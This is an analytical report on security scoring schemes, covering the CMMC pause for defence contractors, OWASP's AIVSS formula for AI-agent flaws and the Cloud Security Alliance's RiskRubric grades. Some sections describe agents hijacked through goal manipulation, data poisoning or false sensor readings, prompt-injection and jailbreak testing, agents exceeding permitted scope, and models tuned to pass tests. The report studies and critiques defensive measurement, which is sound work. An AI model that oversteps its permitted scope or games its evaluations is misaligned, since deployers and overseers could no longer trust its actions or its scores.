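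Morgan Lewis' *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements but Cybersecurity Obligations Remain* (2026) explains that, for now, contracts at Level 1 and Level 2 can require no more than a self-assessment. The department says it will also carry out "select government-led assessments", but it has not promised to inspect every contractor. Contractors must still meet the 110 requirements and still risk a False Claims Act case. They are back to roughly the arrangement under which MORSECORP filed its score of 104, plus the yearly affirmation.

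### Cost, capacity and the value of compliance

The department gave cost as its main reason for the suspension. The US Small Business Administration estimates that third-party certification can cost a small firm about $593,800, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). The department used to answer such complaints by saying that money spent on safeguards already required by existing contracts was not a cost of CMMC (Department of Defense, *CMMC FAQs*). It now largely agrees with the critics and says that the programme is driving innovative companies out of defence work.

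The suspension spares companies the cost of the inspection, but they must still pay for the safeguards. The main burdens the Cyber AB lists for itself include an outside IT provider, Microsoft licences, paperwork, a practice assessment and the work of staying compliant. Most of these would remain without an inspection. But government staff carried out the Cyber AB's official assessment, so its list doesn't include a private assessor's fee. A small contractor that avoids this fee could still save a substantial sum.

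The shortage of assessors is easier to quantify. ACRA, a trade association, reports that the department cited more than 100,000 companies needing assessment and only about 100 accredited assessment firms. To assess every company once every three years, each firm would have to complete more than 300 assessments a year. Together, the firms had issued only about 2,000 certificates since early 2025. The Cyber AB replies that the number of assessors was growing and would have been sufficient by the end of 2028, when the original rollout was due to finish. That may have been achievable, but a pause gives assessment firms little reason to hire and train more people.

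A slower rollout could have dealt with part of this problem. The department might, for example, have inspected a random sample of contractors each year and published how inaccurate their self-assessed scores were. This would not have certified every supplier, but any contractor that inflated its score would have risked inspection. The "select government-led assessments" could serve the same purpose if the department chose some of them at random.

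Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, raised a more basic objection in September 2026: "Compliance doesn't equal security" (quoted in Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). Davies argued that an assessment describes a company on one day while threats keep changing, and that CMMC concentrates on protecting data and neglects the equipment that runs production lines. The Cyber AB partly agrees. It says much of the required documentation adds work without a matching reduction in risk, and that multi-factor authentication, access control, logging and patching did the most for its own security.

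These are good reasons to doubt the score's validity, but they give little support for self-assessment, because a contractor that scores itself every three years uses the same requirements and formula, and its result also reflects a single point in time. The suspension removes a check on whether the score is accurate, without resolving whether it measures the right thing. Continuous monitoring might improve both accuracy and validity, provided someone other than the contractor can see the data.

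In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026), Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer of the department, opposed loosening the standard. Davies, however, said that more than half of the over 1,100 responses to the department's request for comments favoured the suspension and some reform. Many respondents would have had to pay for the inspections, so the responses are better evidence of how burdensome contractors find the programme than of whether it works. Davies also acknowledged that the department still had to work out how contractors would prove they follow the rules.

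The task force outlined several short- and medium-term steps in October, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026), but the inspections remained on hold. In December a Florida assessment firm sued the Pentagon over the pause, arguing that the department bypassed public rulemaking when it stopped the independent checks (DiMolfetta, Wilkers and colleagues, *Cyber auditor sues Pentagon over pause on CMMC audit requirements*, 2026).

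## OWASP's severity score for AI agents

The AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) rates a single flaw in a single AI agent, whereas the defence contractors' score counts the safeguards an organisation lacks. An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to plan and carry out tasks with outside tools. OWASP, a non-profit foundation best known for its Top 10 lists of software risks, publishes AIVSS to help security teams decide which flaws to deal with first. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) announced version 0.8 in March 2026, and it was still the latest version in July, according to *AI Risk Scoring Frameworks* (Westcott, 2026). OWASP published version 0.8 jointly with the makers of AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents, and has mapped the score to that certificate.

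AIVSS starts from a flaw's CVSS score and raises it according to what the agent can do. OWASP's example is a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on a database. This is already serious in a passive reporting tool, but it can do far more damage in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor.

### How a flaw gets its score

An assessor gets the CVSS score by answering 11 questions about the flaw. Five concern how hard the attack is, such as whether the attacker needs an account. The other six concern damage to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data and services, first in the flawed system and then in any others the attack reaches. A published rule turns the answers into a number from 0 to 10. OWASP accepts only version 4.0 of CVSS, because version 3.1 did not rate damage to other systems separately, and an attacker who takes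 over an agent can often reach many other systems.

The assessor then rates the agent on ten factors, scoring each 0 if absent, 0.5 if partially present and 1 if fully present.

| Factor | Rated 0 | Rated 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone in live or critical systems |
| Tools | Read-only tools, or none | Broad and powerful tools |
| Language | Accepts only structured input | Plain-language prompts drive its plans and tools |
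| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Acts on many signals from its environment |
| Non-determinism | Follows fixed rules | Varies widely, with weak guardrails |
| Opacity | Logs fully explain its actions | Nobody can trace why it acted |
| Persistence | No memory | Remembers across sessions |
| Identity | One fixed account | Can take on other roles as it runs |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works within a complex network of agents |
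| Self-modification | Cannot change itself | Can alter its tools or write and run code |

Two formulas combine the results:

AARS = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + AARS) × mitigation factor

The Agentic AI Risk Score (AARS) is the amount added for the agent's abilities. Multiplying by 10 − CVSS keeps the total from passing 10. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if someone has published a working attack or a detailed walkthrough, and 0.50 if the attack is only theoretical. OWASP makes 0.97 the default, arguing that published attacks on agents are easy to reuse because many consist of ordinary sentences.

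Suppose a flaw has a CVSS score of 6.0, the agent's factors add up to 7, and a working attack is public. AARS is 4 × 0.7 × 0.97 = 2.716, which brings the total to 8.716. The final score also depends on how well the assessor thinks existing defences deal with the flaw.

| Defences against the flaw | Mitigation factor | Score | Severity band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent or ineffective (the default) | 1.00 | 8.7 | High |
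| Partial: incomplete, unreliable or untested | 0.83 | 7.2 | High |
| Strong: tested, and dependable in real operation | 0.67 | 5.8 | Medium |

The bands come from CVSS. Low ends at 3.9, Medium at 6.9 and High at 8.9, and anything from 9.0 up is Critical.

AIVSS appears able to score flaws that have no entry in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, although Westcott says it can't. OWASP's own examples are ten invented scenarios, and OWASP worked out their CVSS scores itself. An assessor who finds a new flaw in an agent will often have to work out the CVSS score too, so every number in the formula may rest on one person's judgement.

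### How much depends on the mitigation rating

Moving from no mitigation to partial mitigation lowers the example's score by about 1.5 points. To get the same reduction by restraining the agent, its owner would have to lower nearly four of the ten factors from 1 to 0.

The total before mitigation can't exceed 10, so a flaw with strong mitigation can't score above 6.7. That keeps it below High, even if attackers are exploiting it and the agent has the maximum rating on every factor. Partial mitigation caps the score at 8.3, which rules out Critical. If a company's policy is to fix every High and Critical flaw within 30 days, an assessor can exempt any flaw from the deadline by rating its mitigation as strong.

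OWASP calls the CVSS score a "risk floor", but the mitigation factor can bring the final score below it. With a factor sum of 5, a public attack and strong mitigation, a flaw with a CVSS score of 9.0 gets (9.0 + 0.485) × 0.67, or 6.4. Some reduction is reasonable, since a defence that blocks an attack makes the flaw less dangerous. But a reader who sees only the 6.4 cannot tell how much the defence lowered the score. A flaw with a CVSS score of 3.0, in an agent with the same factor sum and no mitigation, also scores 6.4. The first flaw's score rises to 9.5 if its defence fails.

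A reader needs the inputs to tell these cases apart, but OWASP makes reporting them alongside the score optional. Its template for machine-readable reports does require them, so anyone with a completed file can recalculate the score. The template's automatic check covers only the format of the file and the range of each number, so a score that does not follow from its inputs would still pass, although OWASP says the template ensures consistent calculation. The template also has no separate field for the evidence behind a rating.

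OWASP says the score's designers agreed on the value of 0.67 among themselves, and calls it provisional until organisations report how well their mitigations work. The designers went no lower because, they argue, no defence can fully remove the risk from an agent's unpredictable behaviour. But 0.67 also multiplies the CVSS part of the score, so the same limit applies even to a flaw in a system with a factor sum of zero. Raising the value to 0.70 would bring the worst strongly mitigated flaws to 7.0, which counts as High.

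An assessor can also count one safeguard twice. Suppose the owner of the agent in the first example requires a person to approve every action. This lowers the autonomy rating from 1 to 0 and the score from 8.7 to 8.3. If the assessor instead leaves autonomy at 1 and calls the approval step a partial mitigation, the score is 7.2. Doing both lowers the score to 6.9, which is rated Medium. OWASP's scoring procedure has no rule against counting a safeguard twice, although safeguards such as lists of approved tools already lower the ratings for several factors.

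### Arithmetic on ranks

OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal, meaning they show only order. It tells users not to average them and to go by the severity band instead of the decimals. Yet the formula adds, subtracts and multiplies CVSS scores, the three levels of each factor and the three mitigation ratings, which are all ordinal too.

The numbers assigned to the factor levels can change which agent scores higher. Suppose two agents have the same flaw, with a CVSS score of 4.0, a public attack and no mitigation. Agent A has five factors fully present and five absent, while Agent B has nine partly present and one absent. OWASP counts a partly present factor as 0.5, so A's factors total 5 and B's total 4.5. Using 0.6 instead would keep the three levels in the same order but raise B's total to 5.4, above A's.

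| Value given to "partial" | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.9, Medium | 6.6, Medium |
| 0.6 | 6.9, Medium | 7.1, High |

Agent B overtakes Agent A and moves up a band, although neither the agents nor the assessor's ratings have changed. Bands therefore don't remove the problem, because they are based on the calculated score. They also exaggerate some small differences. In OWASP's examples, a poisoned company database scores 8.9 and an attack on a water-treatment agent scores 9.2, so they fall into different bands. An assistant that an attacker has gradually steered into giving wrong answers scores 7.1 but shares a band with the database.

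Because the formula multiplies the agent's factor sum by 10 − CVSS, it adds most to the flaws that do the least harm by themselves. With a factor sum of 7.5 and the default settings, a flaw with a CVSS score of 0, which means no severity, would score 7.3 and be rated High. Seven of OWASP's ten examples have a factor sum of 7.5 or more.

The clearest case is the steered assistant, whose flaw has a CVSS score of only 2.1. The agent's abilities add the other 5.0 points. OWASP concludes that the owner should restrict what the agent can do, because patching the flaw would barely change the score. That may well be good advice, but the score would barely change because a large part of it reflects how powerful the agent is, whether or not an attacker has a flaw to exploit. Even if a patch brought the CVSS score down to 0, the formula would still give 6.3.

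The formula also pushes scores towards the top of the scale. CVSS rates three of the ten examples Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low. AIVSS rates seven Critical and three High. A team that followed OWASP's advice to treat all scores within a band as equal would have to treat the seven Critical examples as equally urgent. OWASP chose serious scenarios and assumed no mitigation, so the scores for a real list of flaws would probably be more spread out.

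OWASP's longer-term response is to add decision trees based on Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). A decision tree is a series of questions whose answers lead to a decision about what to do. OWASP intends the trees to turn AIVSS severity bands into decisions, so they would still depend on the arithmetic behind those bands. A tree would avoid that arithmetic if its questions were directly about whether attackers are using the flaw and whether the agent can act without approval.

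Teams that use both methods are also likely to get conflicting advice. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared CVSS, SSVC and two other systems on the same vulnerabilities and found little or no agreement. CVSS and EPSS, a system that predicts whether attackers will exploit a flaw, agreed no more often than they would by chance. Both may still be right, since a severe flaw may be unlikely to attract attackers, but a team needs to decide in advance which result takes priority.

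### From one flaw to a whole system

AIVSS has no formula for scoring a whole system. Its report template lists an agent's flaws with a score for each, but no total. OWASP recommends that a company committee use these scores and its own judgement to class each agent as High, Moderate or Low risk. The class determines how much testing the agent needs before release. OWASP does not explain how to turn a list of scores into a class.

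Averaging the scores of an agent's flaws would be misleading, even if each score were a true measurement. Suppose an agent has one known flaw, which scores 9.0. If a tester finds another that scores 5.0, the average drops to 7.0, and the agent looks safer even though it has more known flaws. Fixing the less severe flaw would raise the average back to 9.0.

Using the highest score avoids this, and it relies only on the order of the scores, not the distances between them. But the result still depends on how thoroughly the agent has been tested. An untested agent has no known flaws, so its highest score could be lower than that of a safer, well-tested agent.

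*AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization*, an online tool, applies the ten factors to whole AI systems. It treats CVSS scores as ranked labels, so it sorts and groups them without doing arithmetic. This handles the problem of scale better than OWASP's formula does. But the ten factors mostly describe how much an agent can do, which is a poor guide to how well its owner has defended it.

### Whether two assessors would agree

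*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on repeatability. It studies a Google protocol that lets AI agents shop and pay on people's behalf. One rater used AIVSS to score 48 possible threats to the protocol. Eight other people from universities and industry then rated 25 of these threats, each judging 15. They answered the CVSS questions and rated the ten factors, and the researchers calculated the scores.

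Pairs of raters who judged the same threat put it in the same band 92 per cent of the time, and the eight raters matched the original band in 111 of 120 ratings. But only eight of the 48 threats reached High in any setting, and raters often agree by chance when most answers fall in the same band. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.80. Its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.52 to 0.98, so the true level of agreement could be anywhere from modest to almost perfect.

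The test also left out mitigation, the input that changes the score most. Aviv and colleagues assumed no mitigation throughout, so nobody had to judge whether a defence was partial or strong, which two assessors could easily disagree about. When two people rated software projects with the Southampton questionnaire, *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* found that their disagreements were concentrated on safeguards that the documentation described but no specific file confirmed.

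The study used version 0.5 of AIVSS, which averaged the CVSS score and the factor sum before applying the multipliers. Applying the version 0.8 formula to the study's ratings for two of the threats gives very different results.

| Threat | CVSS | Factor sum | Version 0.5 | Version 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding false information to the shopping agent | 8.3 | 6.5 | 7.2, High | 9.4, Critical |
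| Reusing a payment authorisation | 8.9 | 4.0 | 6.3, Medium | 9.3, Critical |

The comparison is approximate because version 0.8 also changed some of the factors. The new formula fixes a fault in the old average, which allowed a low factor sum to reduce a severe flaw's rating to Medium. But a buyer can't compare two AIVSS scores without knowing which version produced each, and the agreement that Aviv and colleagues measured may not hold for version 0.8.

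OWASP's examples suggest its own assessors interpret the factors loosely. The steered assistant gets 1 for self-modification because it "updates its own goal state". Under the scoring guide, agents get 1 if they can alter their tools or control flow, or can write and run code, and 0.5 if they can change only their own prompts or settings. Giving the assistant 0.5 would lower the flaw's score from 7.1 to 6.7 and its severity from High to Medium.

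Older research on CVSS gives more reason for doubt. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder and colleagues surveyed 196 users of CVSS 3.1, who had an average of 6.5 years' experience with it. Each rated four of eight security problems. The researchers chose common types of flaw that experienced assessors said were hard to rate.

One question was whether an attack comes over a network or takes place on the victim's own computer. For a flaw in the Chrome browser, the official guidance gives the network as the answer, but about 30 per cent of respondents chose the computer. For a flaw in Adobe Acrobat, which an attacker exploits by getting someone to open a malicious document, the official answer is the computer, but about 40 per cent chose the network.

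When participants repeated their ratings nine months later, 68 per cent changed a severity rating. The design of CVSS explained more of the inaccuracy than participants' experience and knowledge of the official documents did. Wunder and colleagues also cite an earlier survey on CVSS version 2, in which 38 per cent of ratings differed in severity from those in the US government's vulnerability database.

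These findings may overstate the problem for AIVSS. Wunder and colleagues deliberately picked difficult cases, and CVSS version 4.0 has replaced the question of whether an attack spreads beyond the flawed component, one of the most disputed. The AIVSS formula also reduces the effect of disagreements over CVSS scores. In the first example, a one-point change in the CVSS score changes the AIVSS score by only about 0.3 before mitigation. But Aviv and colleagues gave their raters written scenarios and two practice cases, which probably made agreement easier than it would be for assessors who have to investigate a live system.

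### Severity and risk

Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that AIVSS scores reflect the risk from real attacks. FIRST, which maintains CVSS, says that CVSS measures severity and should not be used to measure risk, which also depends on factors such as financial losses and the threat of injury. In work that Wunder and colleagues review, Spring and others argued in 2018 that the CVSS formula has no empirical or theoretical justification. They later added that it doesn't account for context or consequences for human life.

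In one of OWASP's examples, malware gives false readings to an agent that runs a water-treatment plant, and the agent shuts off a city's water. The CVSS score is 6.9, which is only Medium. AIVSS raises it to 9.2, which seems closer to the true severity, but the increase comes from the agent's powers rather than from the harm to people who lose their water. An agent with the same powers over a brewery's pumps would get the same score.

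The only check OWASP reports on its results is a survey of the project's contributors. In December 2025, they ranked the ten risk categories that the examples illustrate. They ranked manipulation of an agent's goals near the top, but its example, the steered assistant, has the lowest score of the ten. They ranked cascading failures, in which one agent's errors spread to others, near the bottom, but that example scores 9.4. This mismatch doesn't prove the formula wrong, because one example can't represent a whole category. But the survey is also weak evidence for the formula, because the respondents had worked on the project and nobody compared their rankings with actual attacks.

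Scores can also go out of date quickly. OWASP calls for a new assessment whenever an agent's tools, models or memory change materially. Westcott counted 555 releases of OpenAI's Codex, an AI coding tool, between January and mid-July 2026. He assumed that 3 per cent of them made material changes, which would have required a company using Codex to rescore the same flaw about 17 times. Westcott's employer, Spektion, sells a competing approach based on watching how software behaves.

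Westcott also points out that an agent's developer knows best how it works, while the company that deploys it decides which tools and permissions it gets. Neither can rate all ten factors well without information from the other. A developer who publishes one AIVSS score has to assume a particular setup, and a customer who gives the agent more access will need to calculate a new score.

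## The Cloud Security Alliance's grades for AI models

RiskRubric, which the Cloud Security Alliance launched in 2025, gives each AI model a total score from 0 to 100 and a grade from A to F. OWASP's formula scores only one flaw at a time, so a committee has to judge the whole agent. The alliance built RiskRubric with the AI security companies Noma Security, Haize Labs and Harmonic Security.

Anyone can look up the grades for free. Hugging Face, which hosts more than 500,000 models, suggests in *Democratizing AI Safety with RiskRubric.ai* (2025) that buyers set a minimum total score, such as 75.

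### From test prompts to a grade

RiskRubric calls its component scores pillars. Sima (2025), in *Announcing RiskRubric.ai*, describes the evidence behind the original six.

| Pillar | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Published data sources, training disclosures and licence terms |
| Reliability | How much the model's output varies in repeated tests |
| Security | Attempts at prompt injection, jailbreaks and hostile code execution |
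| Privacy | Whether the model asks for personal data or leaks its training data |
| Safety | Whether filters for harmful content withstand adversarial prompts |
| Reputation | The model's history and improvement over time |

Some of the evidence therefore comes from attacking the model and some from reading what its maker has published. Harmonic Security's *Introducing RiskRubric* (2025) stresses that the makers don't have to submit anything. This avoids the main weakness of the questionnaires, which is that the owner supplies every answer, but the Transparency pillar still depends on the makers' documents.

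Each pillar combines several narrower measures, called indicators. *RiskRubric* (Reavis, 2025) describes how the scanner, the software that runs the tests, collects evidence for three of them. For prompt injection, it sends hostile prompts and logs transcripts that show where the model ignored its restrictions or revealed its hidden instructions. For misinformation, it compares the model's answers with trusted references. For leaks of personal data, it probes the model and tags any leaked data by severity. The indicators feed into the pillar scores, which feed into the total score and letter grade.

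The transcripts would be the most useful part for checking a score, because readers could judge whether each "successful" attack had succeeded. At launch, buyers could download the report cards, and Sima promised detailed test logs in the following months.

Public descriptions of the testing differ. Sima gives more than 200 adversarial prompts per model, while Gal Moyal of Noma Security, quoted by ReversingLabs, describes thousands, covering 125 risky behaviours. Sima also describes a monthly refresh, while the Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Overview* (2025) describes daily scoring. The testing may have grown, but the number of prompts affects how precise a score can be, since 200 prompts spread over 125 behaviours would be fewer than two each.

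### How the 2026 revision changes a score

The alliance announced a second version in June 2026. According to *RiskRubric Updates* (Catteddu, 2026), this version will also rate AI agents and MCP servers, and will replace the Reputation pillar with Excessive Agency, which covers whether a system stays within its permitted scope. Catteddu says the old pillar confused a vendor's track record with its model's behaviour.

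The revision also changes the weights. Suppose a model has the pillar scores below, and the total is their weighted mean.

| Pillar | Score | Old weight | Points | New weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 60 | 15% | 9.00 | 16% | 9.60 |
| Reliability | 90 | 20% | 18.00 | 16% | 14.40 |
| Security | 90 | 25% | 22.50 | 20% | 18.00 |
| Privacy | 90 | 20% | 18.00 | 16% | 14.40 |
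| Safety | 85 | 15% | 12.75 | 16% | 13.60 |
| Reputation | 95 | 5% | 4.75 | 0% | 0 |
| Excessive Agency | 40 | 0% | 0 | 16% | 6.40 |
| Total | | | 85.0 | | 76.4 |

The new pillar alone lowers the total by 8.6 points, although the model has not changed. If the model had scored 95 for Excessive Agency, as it did for Reputation, its total would have risen from 85.0 to 85.2. The lower total may well be more informative, since a buyer of an agent should want to know that it oversteps its limits. But a buyer who compares last year's 85.0 with this year's 76.4 could easily conclude that the model got worse.

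The revision can also reverse a ranking. A second model that scores 80 on every pillar gets 80 under both versions, which is 5 points below the first model under the old weights and 3.6 points above it under the new ones.

A model with poor security can even get a higher total, because Security now counts for 20 per cent instead of 25. If it scores 50 for Security and 90 for everything else, its total rises from 80 to 82. A buyer who cares mainly about attacks should set a minimum score for the Security pillar as well as for the total.

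All these totals depend on the assumption that the overall score is a plain weighted mean, which the published percentages suggest but do not establish. Catteddu adds that the scoring will be tuned for each type of service. The summary of the Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Scoring Methodology* (2026) describes scores based on impact, likelihood and attack success rates, and mentions "dynamic risk weighting". If the weights depend on the type of service or on the test results, an outsider can't recalculate a total from the six percentages alone. The alliance could settle this by publishing a worked example for one real model, from raw test results to final grade.

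The choice of formula could matter as much as the weights. With a weighted geometric mean, the first model would score 84.2 under the old weights and 73.4 under the new ones. The second score would fall below a minimum of 75, which the model meets with the ordinary mean.

*AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) uses a different safeguard in its trust score for AI agents. The score is a weighted mean of ten components, but it is capped at 30 if security or either of two other components scores 29.9 or below. The cap makes a serious failure hard to miss, but it also means that a tiny change in one component can cause a large jump in the total. If RiskRubric applied the same cap to Excessive Agency, raising that pillar from 29.9 to 30 would lift the first model's total from 30 to 74.8. Nag and colleagues say their weights still need empirical calibration.

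The alliance scheduled the new platform for the third quarter of 2026, according to its *CSAI Foundation Announces RiskRubric V2 as the Next Key Milestone* (2026). By early December, the alliance did not appear to have announced the launch. Tumeryk, one of the scanning companies, opened a test version of its own RiskRubric assessment service in June. A vendor could therefore advertise a score on the new pillars before the alliance publishes any.

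### What agreement between scanners can establish

The first version of RiskRubric relied on one scanner. The second will accept scores from several organisations, starting with Deloitte Italy, PointGuard AI and Tumeryk, and will attach a confidence index based on how many scanners contributed. Catteddu argues that relying on one scanner provides only one viewpoint and creates a single point of failure.

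Agreement between scanners would be useful evidence of repeatability. If three companies test the same model and all score it about 76, the result probably doesn't come from a bug in one company's software. But the number of scanners doesn't show how closely they agree. Scores of 70, 70 and 70 deserve much more confidence than scores of 50, 70 and 90, though both sets have the same average and come from three scanners. Publishing the individual scores would let buyers see the difference.

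Scanners can also agree because they make the same mistake. They collect more replies than people can read, so they use automated judges, usually language models, to decide whether each attack succeeded. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, 2026) used a type of judge that wrongly counts about 12 per cent of failed attacks in a standard validation set as successes. At that rate, three scanners whose judges made independent errors would all misgrade the same failed attack about once in 580 cases, while three scanners sharing one judge would do so about once in eight.

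This problem may be worst for the weakest models. Pal tested 12 models and had a person recheck about 80 replies from each. Agreement between the judge and the person, corrected for chance, was 0.91 for two of the most resistant models but only 0.71 for the model with the highest attack success rate. Across all 12, agreement fell as the attack success rate rose (correlation −0.96). The judge's stated confidence was only weakly related to its accuracy, so it was little help in spotting errors. With one reviewer and so few replies per model, small differences between models mean little, but the overall pattern is strong.

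Even with different judges, the RiskRubric scanners could still share some errors because they all work from the alliance's list of indicators. If that list omits a type of attack, the scanners can all miss it and still agree. To check whether they find real weaknesses, the alliance could have them test a model with a planted flaw, without disclosing the flaw.

### Scanning companies that also sell AI security

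The release *RiskRubric.ai Now Generally Available as the First-Ever AI Model Risk Leaderboard* calls RiskRubric's assessments "vendor-neutral". None of the founding companies is known mainly for making the models it rates, but they sell AI security, as SandboxAQ does.

The scanning companies have also helped write the rules. *Tumeryk joins Cloud Security Alliance on AI risk scoring* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Tumeryk's chief executive, Rohit Valia, co-wrote the paper that sets out the new version. Tumeryk also worked on the scoring method. PointGuard AI, which has AI security customers and has been testing more than 20,000 public MCP servers, helped define how RiskRubric should judge such servers. There are good reasons to involve people who run these tests every day, but they may favour indicators their own products already measure. That would make their scanners look thorough and leave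 gaps that nobody has a financial incentive to find.

Catteddu lists five duties for scanners. Each must:

- cover the full set of indicators for at least one type of service;
- keep the raw results of its tests for audit;
- state which version of the method it uses;
- disclose when it scores a product made by its own organisation or an affiliate; and
- produce stable scores, "within reasonable bounds", when it tests the same target again.

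The duty to keep raw results is the most valuable of these, because without them nobody could verify an old score after the model had changed. But it needs to specify which records the scanner must keep, for how long, and who may ask to see them. An auditor would want the exact model version, settings, prompts, replies and judge's decisions. "Reasonable bounds" also needs a number, because if the minimum is 75, a scanner whose results vary by 5 points could pass the first model in one run and fail it in the next.

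The disclosure rule covers a company's own products but doesn't mention its customers. CIO Influence's *Tumeryk Partners with Cloud Security Alliance, Co-Authors Industry AI Risk Framework* lists AI developers and technology vendors among the intended users of Tumeryk's assessment service. A vendor that pays for an assessment is not an affiliate, but the scanning company still has a reason to please it. The alliance could require every published score to state who paid for the test and whether the scanning company sells anything else to that customer. It could also require vendors to register each test before it starts, so that they couldn't pay for several tests and publish only the best score.

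A similar conflict of interest can arise when the software uses an AI model as the judge. *AgentAudit* used one of the five models in its trial to score all five. This doesn't show that the judge favoured itself, but readers need to know it. RiskRubric's rule on affiliated products would cover this case only if the alliance applied it to the judge's maker as well as the scanner's owner.

Rosario Mastrogiacomo, a security executive quoted by ReversingLabs, expects vendors to dispute their scores as the rankings become influential. John Carberry, another executive, warns that developers could tune a model to score well without fixing its underlying flaws. The testing Moyal describes may partly prevent this, because thousands of varied prompts are harder to prepare for than a short fixed list. Scanners would still have to keep some prompts secret, which makes the test harder for outsiders to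 check. A sensible compromise would be to give an auditor access to all the prompts and publish only a sample.

### Testing how much the weights matter

Makers of country rankings have an established way to test their weights. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which co-wrote the OECD handbook, audits the Global Innovation Index, an annual ranking of more than 100 countries. The index combines five pillars on inputs, such as institutions and research, with two on outputs. The auditors recalculate the ranking thousands of times under different assumptions and check how far each country moves.

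In several editions, the auditors drew 1,000 random sets of weights. Each input pillar's weight could vary from 10 to 30 per cent of the input score, where it is normally 20, and each output pillar's from 40 to 60 per cent of the output score, where it is normally 50. The auditors ran each set with arithmetic and geometric means, and with and without estimates for missing data, which produced 4,000 simulated rankings. For each country they reported the range that contained 90 per cent of its simulated ranks. This range covered roughly ten places or fewer for most countries, but more than 20 for a few. A rank of 40th is fairly secure if the range is 38th to 43rd, but not if it is 30th to 52nd.

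The same approach works on the two invented models. Suppose each weight can rise or fall by up to a quarter, and all the weights are then rescaled to total 100 per cent.

| | First model | Rival scoring 80 on every pillar |
|---|---|---|
| Old pillars, published weights | 85.0 | 80 |
| Old pillars, varied weights | 82.7 to 86.7 | 80 |
| New pillars, published weights | 76.4 | 80 |
| New pillars, varied weights | 71.8 to 80.3 | 80 |

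Under the old pillars, the first model beats its rival whatever the weights, so an auditor who varied only the weights would have judged its lead secure. The lead disappears once Excessive Agency replaces Reputation. Auditing the weights therefore shows how much a ranking depends on them, but it doesn't show whether the index has the right components. It would still help a buyer here, because under the new pillars the first model's score ranges from below 75 to well above it as the weights change. Whether the model passes therefore depends partly on weights that the alliance chose by judgement.

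An outsider could run this test on RiskRubric's original scores now, because the report cards list a score for each pillar. The most useful result for buyers would be the share of simulations in which each model passes a common minimum. Hugging Face reported a median total of 81 in September 2025, only 6 points above the minimum it suggested, so the result could be uncertain for many models. The new version can't be tested this way until the alliance publishes Excessive Agency scores.

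The test should also vary how scorers treat missing information. If the maker of a closed model publishes nothing about its training data, a scorer could give the model zero for that indicator, leave the indicator out or estimate a value. Each choice might be defensible, but they could produce quite different Transparency scores.

### Components that overlap and scores that depend on the other models

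Auditors of an index also look for components that measure nearly the same thing, because such components count it twice. Pal gives a clear example in a composite safety score for the 12 models, which the paper labels "descriptive only". The score is the geometric mean of four components:

- the attack success rate when harmful requests come inside published jailbreak prompts;
- the share of confused replies, which neither clearly refuse nor clearly comply;
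- the increase in the attack success rate when the jailbreak prompts replace plain requests; and
- the gap between the success rates for cybercrime and for requests related to weapons of mass destruction.

The attack success rate and its increase over the rate for plain requests have a correlation of 0.996. Few plain requests succeed, so the increase is close to the final rate. For one model the two figures are 70.8 and 59.0 per cent, and for a much more resistant one they are 12.6 and 10.8 per cent. Each of the four components has a quarter of the weight, so about half of the composite depends on resistance to jailbreaks. Pal acknowledges that the composite counts the attack success rate twice.

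RiskRubric may have a milder form of this problem. Hugging Face found that models with stronger security defences almost always scored better on Safety too, and concluded that better security directly reduces harmful output. That may be true, but overlapping tests could produce the same pattern, since scanners use adversarial prompts for both pillars. Security and Safety together make up 36 per cent of the new weight. If they largely measure the same ability, two good scores give a buyer less evidence than they seem to. Anyone could easily calculate the correlation from the published scores, but they would need to compare the prompts to explain it.

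Pal's composite also depends on which models are in the group. On each component, the best of the 12 models scores 100 and the worst scores 0, with the others spaced between them. Attack success rates range from 9.4 to 70.8 per cent, so Llama-3.2-1B, with a rate of 65.6, scores 100 × (70.8 − 65.6) ÷ (70.8 − 9.4), or about 8.5. If Pal had left out the model with the 70.8 per cent rate, Llama-3.2-1B would have had the highest rate and scored 0 on that component. Because the composite is a geometric mean, that zero would have reduced Llama-3.2-1B's composite score from about 20 to 0, even though its replies had not changed.

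The Cloud Security Alliance lists normalisation, which means converting results to a common scale, among the steps in RiskRubric's method. Adding a model would not change existing scores if RiskRubric uses fixed reference points, but it could if RiskRubric scales results against the other rated models. In that case, a buyer would need to know which models were in the group when a score was calculated. Such relative scores can be useful for comparing models tested together, but they are unsuitable for a fixed minimum such as 75.

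### Comparing scores with later breaches

Audits of weights and overlap don't show whether higher-scoring systems suffer fewer successful attacks. Companies that sell security ratings of other companies have tried to answer this question for their own scores by comparing them with breaches. They base the scores on signs such as missing patches on internet-facing computers.

SecurityScorecard says that a company with an F (60 or lower) is 13.8 times more likely to have a breach than a company with an A (90 or higher). Its competitor Bitsight has said that companies it rates at 400 or lower are about five times as likely to have a publicly disclosed breach as those it rates at 700 or higher. SecurityScorecard's higher ratio doesn't show that its ratings are better, because the two firms use different scales and compare different groups. Both firms also have a commercial interest in their own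 figures.

Most individual outcomes can be hard to predict even when one group's risk is many times another's. If one in 500 A-rated companies had a breach in a year, a risk 13.8 times higher would mean that about 2.8 per cent of F-rated companies had one and about 97 per cent did not. An insurer with thousands of customers could use such a rating to set prices, but a buyer would learn much less from it about a single supplier.

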